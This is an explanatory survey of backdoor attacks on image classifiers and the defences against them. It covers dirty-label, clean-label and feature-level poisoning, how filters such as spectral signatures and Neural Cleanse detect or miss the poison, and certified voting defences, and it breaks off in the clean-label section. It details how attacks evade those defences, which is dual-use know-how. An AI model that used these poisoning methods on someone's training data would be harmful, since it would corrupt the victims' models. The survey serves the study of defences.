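# Clean-label and feature-level backdoor attacks as tests of backdoor defences

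## Backdoors, labels and deep features

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model. The model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a secret pattern or alteration, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. These networks learn from labelled examples, often many thousands, and the people who train them rarely check every example. They scrape pictures from the web, download public datasets, or pay another company to do the training, and each of these gives a stranger a chance to influence what the model learns.

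Tampering with training data is called data poisoning, and much of it does not involve backdoors. Early poisoning attacks aimed to reduce a model's overall performance. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a case where altering 3% of the training set reduced a model's test accuracy by 11%, and notes that such damage is easy to detect. These attacks also work best on simple models. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) observes that a large network can memorise the bad examples and still do well on the good ones.

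Poisoning can instead aim at a single input. Shafahi and colleagues imagine a retailer who wants a filter to mark a competitor's email as spam. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can add examples to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it. If the attack works, the filter misclassifies the competitor's email and handles everything else as before.

A backdoor can affect far more than one message, because the trigger is meant to work on any input, including inputs that did not exist when the attacker prepared the poison. However, the attacker must act both during training and at test time, when they apply the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides the field on this basis into training-only attacks and backdoors.

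### BadNets and Blend

The usual testbed is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as bird, frog and airplane. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify any picture containing a trigger as "bird", the target class. The attacker stamps the trigger, a small black-and-white pattern, in the corner of some randomly chosen pictures, labels them all "bird" and puts them into the training set. One of them might show a truck. Nothing about the truck suggests a bird, but the pattern always appears with the label "bird", so the network learns to associate the two. The attacker can then stamp the pattern on any picture and expect the answer "bird". This is called a dirty-label attack because the poisoned examples have wrong labels.

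Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this method in *BadNets* and first tested it on handwritten digits. Their smallest trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in normal images. They ran the attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on no more than 0.09% of triggered digits. They then tested road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and it made the model classify about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it.

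Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model, so they had little reason to limit the number of poisoned images. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 to see how few it needed, and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000.

A patch in the corner is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger over the whole picture instead, in an attack now generally known as Blend. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ is a pattern of the same size, the poisoned image is

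$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. For $k$ they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training set, where someone might look, and make it stronger at test time, since success rose with $\alpha$. Their experiments were on face recognition, with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and 115 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate above 80%. Blend works on ten classes as well. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, a method for training a clean model on poisoned data, measured both BadNets and Blend on CIFAR-10 and found success rates of 100% with a tenth of the training set poisoned, and above 99% with a hundredth.

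Blend hides the trigger but still mislabels the poisoned images, which can expose them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images carried BadNets poison. The 300 or so images whose labels were least likely according to the classifier included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled. That is only a fifth of the poison, but a person who finds two trucks labelled "bird", each with a checkered corner, will probably become suspicious. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by using poisoned examples whose labels a person would call correct.

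### Three measurements

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the probability that the model outputs the target class on a triggered input, given that the true class is some other one. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger applied, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

Papers define ASR differently, so their success rates do not always measure the same quantity. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) also applies the condition after the bar, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not. Without the condition, a model with no backdoor would score close to 10% on a test set with ten equal classes just by recognising the real birds. Chen and colleagues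 counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker can use it to judge how well the backdoor is hidden. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who tests the delivered model on private data and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. A backdoored model can pass this test because the private data contain no triggers. Heavy poisoning does lower clean accuracy, though. When Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data using BadNets, clean accuracy was about 85%, against 89% for a model trained on clean data.

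The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, measured against either the whole training set or the target class alone. On CIFAR-10 the two rates differ by a factor of ten, so 300 poisoned bird pictures are 6% of the birds and 0.6% of the set. The choice of denominator can change what an experiment means, because an attacker who must keep labels correct can only poison pictures that really belong to the target class. Li and colleagues list a rate of 10% for all the attacks they ran, including the clean-label ones. Their wording suggests that this is a share of the whole set, in which case the clean-label attacks poisoned every picture in the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this extreme with their own clean-label attack, and the model came to rely on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the entire target class when the trigger was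 absent.

### Deep features

A classifier is easier to reason about in two parts. The first part, the feature extractor $\varphi$, contains every layer except the last and turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $\varphi(x)$. These numbers are the image's deep features, also called its latent representation. InceptionV3, a standard image network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, computes 2,048 of them. The second part is a single linear layer, which gives each class $c$ the score

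$$s_c = w_c \cdot \varphi(x) + b_c,$$

where the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. The class with the highest score wins. In the space of deep features, then, the border between any two classes is flat, and all the complicated work happens in $\varphi$.

The last layer of a network receives only an image's deep features, so two images that look nothing alike get the same output if their deep features are the same. Shafahi and colleagues exploit this with feature collision. They change an image, too slightly for a person to notice, until its deep features match those of a different image. A human labeller, judging by appearance, gives the changed image the correct label, and the network learns to attach that label to the region of feature space where the other image lies.

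Reusing public networks makes this kind of attack more practical. In transfer learning, a developer takes a public network, freezes $\varphi$ and trains only the last layer on new data. An attacker who downloads the same network can calculate in advance where $\varphi$ maps any altered image.

Ordinary patch attacks also leave traces in deep features. In their road-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger, a yellow square, was present. They had not planned this effect when they chose the trigger. In a feature-level attack, the attacker designs the attack by its effect on deep features, and not only by how the input looks. Leaving a trace in those features is not enough to make an attack feature-level, because nearly every backdoor does so.

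### What the attacker controls

BadNets and Blend use similar methods but are designed for very different attackers. Gu and colleagues assume a training-controlling attacker, who trains the model and hands it to the victim. This attacker can alter the data, the labels and the training procedure, or even set the network's weights by hand. Chen and colleagues assume a data-only attacker, who slips some examples into the training set but has no control over what happens afterwards. This attacker could be an insider on a data-collection team, or someone who posts pictures online and waits for a scraper to collect them.

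Guo and colleagues call these two situations full control and partial control, and show that they differ in what a defender can examine. Under full control, a customer buys a finished model from the attacker and never sees the poisoned data. Under partial control, a developer trains on data from strangers and can check all of it for bad examples before training. Correct labels are therefore most useful to an attacker who can only tamper with the data, since one who controls the training can mislabel freely without anyone else inspecting the examples.

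Data-only attackers also differ in what they know. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training set. Turner and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure, though they also test a weaker attacker. In Shafahi and colleagues' work, the attacker knows the network's weights but not its training data. An attacker who targets deep features without access to the victim's network has to compute them on a surrogate model, so the attack depends on the victim's network producing similar features for the same images.

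### Two families that overlap

"Clean-label" describes an attack's labels and "feature-level" describes where its manipulation acts, so an attack can be either, both or neither. BadNets uses wrong labels and a trigger designed in pixels. SIG also works in pixels, by laying a sinusoidal signal over the image, but it keeps the labels correct. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, the Hidden Trigger attack is both clean-label and feature-level, because the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images of the target class so that their deep features come close to those of images carrying the trigger.

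Papers that test defences still tend to put each attack in a single box. Li and colleagues sorted their ten attacks into three groups.

| Group | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | BadNets | Stamps a fixed patch on the image |
| Dirty-label | Trojan | Designs a patch to activate chosen neurons in a trained model |
| Dirty-label | Blend | Mixes a pattern into the whole image |
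| Dirty-label | Dynamic | Generates a different trigger for each image |
| Clean-label | SIG | Lays a sinusoidal signal over the image |
| Clean-label | CL | Makes target-class images hard to classify, then adds a patch |
| Feature-space | Feature collision (FC) | Matches one image's deep features to another's |
| Feature-space | Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST) | Uses a generated image style as the trigger |
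| Feature-space | Latent Backdoor (LBA) | Ties the trigger to the target class's deep features in a pre-trained model |
| Feature-space | Composite Backdoor (CBA) | Builds the trigger by mixing existing harmless features |

CL is the attack of Turner and colleagues, and FC is the feature collision attack from *Poison Frogs*. FC is hard to classify because its labels are clean but it works on the network's internal features. Li and colleagues cite it as a clean-label attack when they review earlier work, but file it under feature-space in their experiments. Abbasi and colleagues treat it as a type of clean-label attack, even though they describe labelling and internal representation as separate axes. The original version is not strictly a backdoor attack, since it has no trigger and changes the model's prediction on one chosen image. The Trojan attack is in the dirty-label group, but it also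 involves the network's internal representation, because the attacker designs a patch around particular neurons.

The sorting can still be useful, but an average over one of its groups is hard to interpret. The feature-space group includes FC, which needs only poisoned data, as well as DFST and LBA, which Li and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same paper as attacks that also manipulate training. If a defence does well on that group, the reason could be the features, the labels or the attacker's powers. Reading the results separately for each attack is safer.

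A dirty-label patch attack adds the same small pattern to different training images and gives them labels that contradict their content. An attacker needs neither the false labels nor the repeated pattern, so a defence that stops only this combination has passed a narrow test. It is also the usual test. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that researchers had tested the vast majority of the defences only against dirty-label attacks.

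## What each kind of defence looks for

Published methods for detecting backdoors look for a few signs that distinguish poisoned data from clean data, or a backdoored model from an ordinary one. A poisoned picture may not fit its label, its deep features may be unusual, or the network may learn it unusually fast. A backdoored model may switch to one class whenever a small pattern appears. Other methods try to repair any suspect model without first detecting a backdoor. Each method relies on an assumption about how backdoor attacks work, and an attack that violates the assumption can get past the defence.

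### Labels that do not fit the picture

In their inspection experiment, Turner and colleagues looked for wrong labels by ranking the training images according to their loss under a classifier trained only on trusted data. Loss measures how badly a model's output fits the label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label. A truck labelled "bird" gets a small $p$ and therefore a high loss.

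About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 images with the highest loss. A random 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average, so ranking by loss found more than thirty times as many as random selection would. Deleting those 20 would probably not have stopped the attack, because about 80 would have remained, which is about as many as BadNets needs.

Clean-label poison can also have a high loss if the attacker has distorted the images, but a person who checks them will find the labels correct.

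### Poison that forms its own group

Other defences examine deep features instead of labels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) observe that a trigger predicts its label very well, so training tends to amplify it. The late layers should therefore show latent separation, meaning that the features of real birds and triggered trucks lie in different places even though the network classifies both as birds.

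Their method begins by training a network on the untrusted data. The defender then takes one class at a time. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training images with that label and $\bar\varphi$ the average of their deep features. The defender subtracts this average from each image's features and finds the direction $v$, a vector of length one, along which the results vary most. In the language of linear algebra, $v$ is the top singular vector of the centred features. Each image gets the score

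$$\tau_i = \big((\varphi(x_i) - \bar\varphi)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender must assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images in a class, then delete 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores. After repeating this for every class, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images. The defender doesn't need to know the target class in advance, but the method also deletes clean images from all the other classes.

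Suppose, for example, that each image has only two deep features. A class has eight clean images, two at each of the points (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0), and two poisoned images at (6,0). The average is (1.2, 0). The squared distances from it add up to 61.6 horizontally and only 4 vertically, so $v$ is horizontal. Each poisoned image scores $(6-1.2)^2 = 23.04$, and no clean image scores more than $(-1-1.2)^2 = 4.84$. If the defender assumes that at most two images are poisoned, the filter deletes three: both poisoned ones and one clean one.

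If the poisoned images are instead at (1,0), the same point as two clean ones, the average becomes (0.2, 0) and $v$ is still horizontal. The poisoned images now score 0.64, while the clean images at (−1,0) score 1.44, so the filter deletes those two clean images first. Its third deletion is one of the four images at (1,0), two of which are clean, so at least one poisoned image remains.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the filter works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If

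$$\|\Delta\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some cut-off along $v$ separates the groups, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each on the wrong side. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, so the squared distance must be at least 15. It is 36 in the first case and 1 in the second. The proof rests on the fact that the gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along the line joining them. When this term is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line. When the attacker uses fewer poisoned images the term shrinks, so the groups have to lie further apart for the guarantee to hold.

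The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the filter did well on the attacks Tran and colleagues tried. They used small triggers, such as a single pixel, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In their main results, the filter left at most 7 of the 500 and at most 57 of the 250. Even with 57 left, the new network put only 2% of triggered images in the target class, against 1.2% for a network trained without poison. They also merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" to see whether more variety among the clean images would hide the poison, but the filter still removed every poisoned image. The filter needed deep features, because the same calculation on raw pixels did not work.

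Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report a real case like the second half of the example in *SPECTRE*, where they tested the filter against a single-pixel trigger with varying numbers of poisoned images. The filter removed the backdoor when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed when there were between 64 and 256. In the failed cases it deleted clean images instead, which left the new model more vulnerable than one trained with no defence. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with 250 images, so the point of failure seems to depend on the trigger and the network as well. The filter can also miss poisoned images because they don't stand apart from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes. The method is still used despite these limits, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025)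 applies it to models of computer code.

### Three changes to the spectral filter

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two clusters in each class instead of one direction. They compress the features from the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and run 2-means, which divides points into the two most compact groups it can find. In the first version of the example, 2-means would put the two images at (6,0) in one group and the eight clean images in the other.

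The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half. If the attacker can have poisoned at most 10% of a class, a cluster that holds less than 10% of it is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other. A high score means that the class really does contain two groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison.
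- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and asks it to classify the images in that cluster. If it gives most of them some other label, they were probably mislabelled.

The first two tests use only the arrangement of the features. Reclassification also depends on wrong labels, so a tight cluster of correctly labelled poisoned examples would tend to pass it. The method needs no trusted data, which was its main advantage over earlier proposals.

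Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found an attack that blurs the two clusters, and designed a method called SCAn in response. SCAn uses information from all classes to judge each one. It treats the deep features of an image in class $t$ as a sum,

$$\varphi(x) = \mu_t + e,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of the class and $e$ is variation within it. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would represent whose face it is, and $e$ would represent pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that $e$ has the same distribution in every class, since everyone can smile or turn their head. They estimate its covariance $S$, a matrix that describes how widely the features spread in each direction, from a small set of trusted images.

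SCAn then compares two explanations of each class. Either the images form one group around a single identity $\mu_t$, or they form two groups around $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same spread $S$. Write $r_i$ for the features of image $i$ and $c_i$ for the group to which SCAn assigns it. The comparison is

$$J_t = \sum_i \Big[(r_i-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_t) - (r_i-\mu_{c_i})^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{c_i})\Big].$$

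Two groups always fit somewhat better than one, so the value of $J_t$ means little by itself. SCAn flags a class if its $J_t$ is far above the typical value for the other classes. Tang and colleagues usually gave SCAn a trusted set a tenth the size of the dataset, but in one test 0.3% was enough.

The assumption about variation is natural for faces and road signs but less obvious for CIFAR-10, where frogs and airplanes do not vary in the same ways. Comparing classes also works best when most of them are clean. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that SCAn is less effective when an attacker uses several triggers with several target classes.

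SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, addresses a different weakness of the spectral filter, which checks the direction in which the features vary most even though clean images can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to poison. If the clean images at (0,1) and (0,−1) in the example were at (0,5) and (0,−5) instead, with the poison still at (6,0), the vertical direction would have the greater variance (100 against 61.6, summed over the class). The filter would then score images along that direction, give the poisoned images a score of zero and delete clean ones.

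SPECTRE therefore rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. In the modified example, the clean images have a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 12.5 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its variance puts every clean image about 1.4 units from the centre and the poisoned ones about 8.5.

The defender does not know which images are clean, so has to estimate the clean mean and covariance from the mix of clean and poisoned images. In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues use an estimator from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when an adversary has corrupted part of the data. The estimator needs many samples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images for 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. The theory behind the estimator also assumes that clean features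 follow a normal distribution.

Whitening leaves one more choice, because the poison may stand out in one direction or in several. SPECTRE gives each whitened feature vector $h_i$ the score

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data. With $\alpha = 0$ the score depends only on the length of $h_i$, so every direction counts equally. As $\alpha$ grows the score puts more weight on the directions with the greatest variance, until only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4. In one test with 250 poisoned images, this left 30 of them in the data, compared with 69 for length alone and 97 for the top direction alone.

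### Examples that the network learns too fast

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method of Li and colleagues, looks for signs of poisoning during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each poisoning a tenth of the data, and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster in all nine, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It makes sense that a network would learn one repeated trigger sooner than the varied images in a class such as birds. Turner and colleagues also found that their poisoned inputs had a training loss similar to that of clean ones, and often much lower.

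Here a low loss is suspicious, whereas in the inspection experiment a high one was, because the losses come from different models. A classifier trained on trusted data has not learned the trigger, so its loss is high on a truck labelled "bird". A network training on the poisoned data soon learns the trigger, and its loss on the same image becomes low.

A defender cannot simply delete the examples with the lowest loss after a few passes. The averages hide poisoned examples that still have a high loss, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 examples to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss. Li and colleagues therefore divide the training into two stages, the first of which widens the gap. For an example with loss $\ell$, the network minimises

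$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell,$$

with the threshold $\gamma$ set to 0.5. While $\ell$ is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Once $\ell$ drops below 0.5, which happens when the network gives the label a probability above about 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples therefore tend to hover around the threshold. The same brake applies to poisoned examples, but their loss falls so quickly that many end up below it anyway. At the end of the stage the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

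In the second stage the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell].$$

The model keeps learning from the other 99% of the data in the usual way, but the minus sign makes it unlearn the isolated examples. Most of the poisoned examples may still be in that 99%. Li and colleagues argue that this matters little, because all the poisoned examples teach the same link between a trigger and a class, so breaking the link for a few of them weakens it for all. They report that isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half the data was poisoned.

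The method needs no trusted data, but the defender must control the training. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid it, because a trigger that the network learns slowly either weakens the attack or requires more poisoned data. In their own measurements, though, feature collision and the Latent Backdoor slowed the drop in loss, so attackers have some scope to evade the method.

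### Small patterns that work on every image

A customer who buys a finished model has no training data to inspect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) was designed for this situation and needs only the model and some correctly labelled images. It relies on the idea that making a model label every picture "bird" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but if the model has a backdoor that targets "bird", the trigger does it with a smaller change.

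For each class $t$, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to that class. The search covers a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta.$$

It then solves

$$\min_{m,\delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

over the available images. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, and favours patterns that change few pixels. The procedure adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

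The result is one mask size for every class, and a backdoored class should have an unusually small one. To decide what counts as unusual, Wang, Yao and colleagues take the median of the sizes and then the median distance from it, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of class $t$ is

$$\frac{\big|\,\|m_t\|_1 - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest mask, or patch of changed pixels, that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. It then computes an anomaly index for the class, which is the distance between its mask size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose nine classes have masks of size 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120, and the tenth has a mask of size 16.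 The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the tenth class has an index of about 4.4 and is flagged. The class with size 80 has an index below 1 and is not.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for all the backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. For the patch attacks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. The defender can use the recovered pattern to block triggered inputs, remove the neurons that respond to it, or train the model to ignore it.

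The method raised some false alarms. In one face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others. Searching every class takes 5.2 hours for that model and up to 17 days for the largest ones, although stopping most searches early reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being a small, fixed pattern of pixels that works on images from every class, and on most classes having no backdoor. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods of this type miss triggers such as a change of image style, which has no particular shape or position to recover.

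### Repair without detection

Some defenders use some trusted images to change a suspect model in a way that should damage any backdoor more than it damages normal performance. They do not try to find the trigger or the poison.

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, relies on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave idle, like those Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign model. As Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe it, the defender runs trusted images through the network and removes the neurons that stay idle until accuracy on those images has dropped by a set amount. The defender then trains the network a little further, a step called fine-tuning, to recover some of the lost accuracy.

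*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) identifies the same premise, that dormant neurons are more likely to carry the backdoor. If an attack makes the trigger use the same neurons as real birds, pruning cannot remove the backdoor without harming the model's ability to recognise birds. Pruning can also harm a model when there is no such overlap. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it quickly reduced their road-sign model's performance.

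Neural Attention Distillation retrains the network without removing any neurons. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a small set of clean images, then uses the copy as a teacher. The defender trains the original network on the same images to give the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the picture each layer's activity is concentrated. If the original network still concentrates on features connected with the backdoor and the teacher does not, matching the maps should correct this. The method therefore assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. Li and colleagues ranked it among the best repair methods available in 2021.

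### Why every detector needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poison as a set of outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics. But proofs in that field rely on a definite assumption about the clean data, such as a normal distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

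In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these data was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is hard to explain why a detector should reject it.

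A model may have a backdoor even if no attacker planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues found that inserting a small tennis ball into a picture could make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training set. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images also makes a model more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural counterparts to most types of planted backdoor, including small patches that work on models downloaded from public sources.

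There are only a few examples, but the argument does not depend on how many there are. If a planted pattern and a natural one have the same relation to the images and labels, no one can tell from the dataset which one an attacker put there. Natural backdoors may also explain the false alarms of Neural Cleanse. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that the 23 extra classes it flagged really were more vulnerable than the rest. If so, Neural Cleanse had detected a real weakness, though not one that an attacker had planted.

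Khaddaj and colleagues accept that they have to assume something too, and propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with the feature, when the training set contains $k$ other images that have it. A higher output means that the model favours the given label more strongly. The strength of the feature is

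$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more example. The assumption has an appealing justification. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defender would have no reason to worry more about the planted one.

To measure these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. The assumption held in seven of eight cases, including four with clean labels. In the eighth, 5% of the training set was poisoned, so even a random half contained enough poison that one more poisoned example made no difference. The assumption held there too when they trained on random 30% samples instead. Checking a dataset this way takes a lot of compute because it requires training so many models.

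### Guarantees and what they cost

Another kind of defence limits the effect of any small number of training examples, so it doesn't have to guess what poison looks like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into $k$ separate parts, train one classifier on each, and have all $k$ classifiers vote on each new image. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an attacker cannot change which part other people's examples go to.

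An inserted example affects one part, and so changes at most one vote. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$, the result cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is no more than

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula divides by two because moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ handles ties, which go to the lower-numbered class. If 140 of 250 classifiers vote "bird" and 100 vote "frog", and "bird" has the lower number, inserting up to 20 images cannot change the answer. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the answer is safe against up to 10 altered images.

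The theorem does not depend on labels, triggers or deep features, so it covers clean-label and feature-level poison as well as BadNets, provided that the attacker only tampers with the data. However, Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee for backdoors assumes the trigger would not work without poison. Under the theorem, the vote on a triggered image will be the same as if the training data had been clean. If a tennis ball already fools a clean model, the guaranteed vote will still be wrong.

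The guarantee also covers only small numbers of changes. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine, equivalent to four altered images, while BadNets needs about 75. Raising $k$ adds votes but leaves each classifier with less data, which makes it less accurate. The theorem holds for any data, but the classifiers are only useful if they can learn the task from features that occur in many examples, which Khaddaj and colleagues see as a hidden assumption. Some important features in real datasets are rare.

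Voting also makes predictions slower, because every classifier has to process every image. Wang and Feizi reduced this slowdown by using narrower networks as the number of parts grew. On a version of ImageNet with small images, 16 such networks took 2.9 hours to train, while a single full-sized one took 5.3 hours. The 16 networks still needed about 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the single network.

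*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat better guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers. Better voting schemes may add little more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when their classifiers are trained as data-efficiently as possible. Much larger guarantees would then require classifiers that can learn from fewer examples.

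## Making correctly labelled images hard to learn

In the simplest clean-label attack, a version of BadNets, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", real birds get the patch and keep their labels. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with each of the ten classes as the target. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images, whereas BadNets with wrong labels needs about 75. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

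Other triggers have the same problem. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tests WaNet and ISSBA, two attacks that normally use wrong labels, with correct labels instead. WaNet warps the image, and ISSBA gives each image its own trigger. On 100 classes from ImageNet, neither attack created a backdoor in either of two standard networks, even with 80% of the target class poisoned.

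A bird with a patch in the corner still looks like a bird, so the network can classify it correctly without using the patch. The arithmetic of training shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the label $y$. For the cross-entropy loss $\ell$, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights for that label is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_y} = -(1-p)\,\varphi(x).$$

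Each training step adds the image's deep features, including any that the trigger produces, to $w_y$ in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the image's label. This factor is only 0.01 once the network gives a patched bird a 99% probability of being a bird, compared with 0.99 for a truck labelled "bird" that gets a probability of 1%. Patched birds can still strengthen the link between the patch and the label early in training, before the network recognises birds, but the link stays weak.

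### Two ways to weaken the natural content

Turner and colleagues make the poisoned images harder for a model to classify without the trigger, though a person still sees the right class. The attacker alters each image slightly, adds the trigger and keeps the original label.

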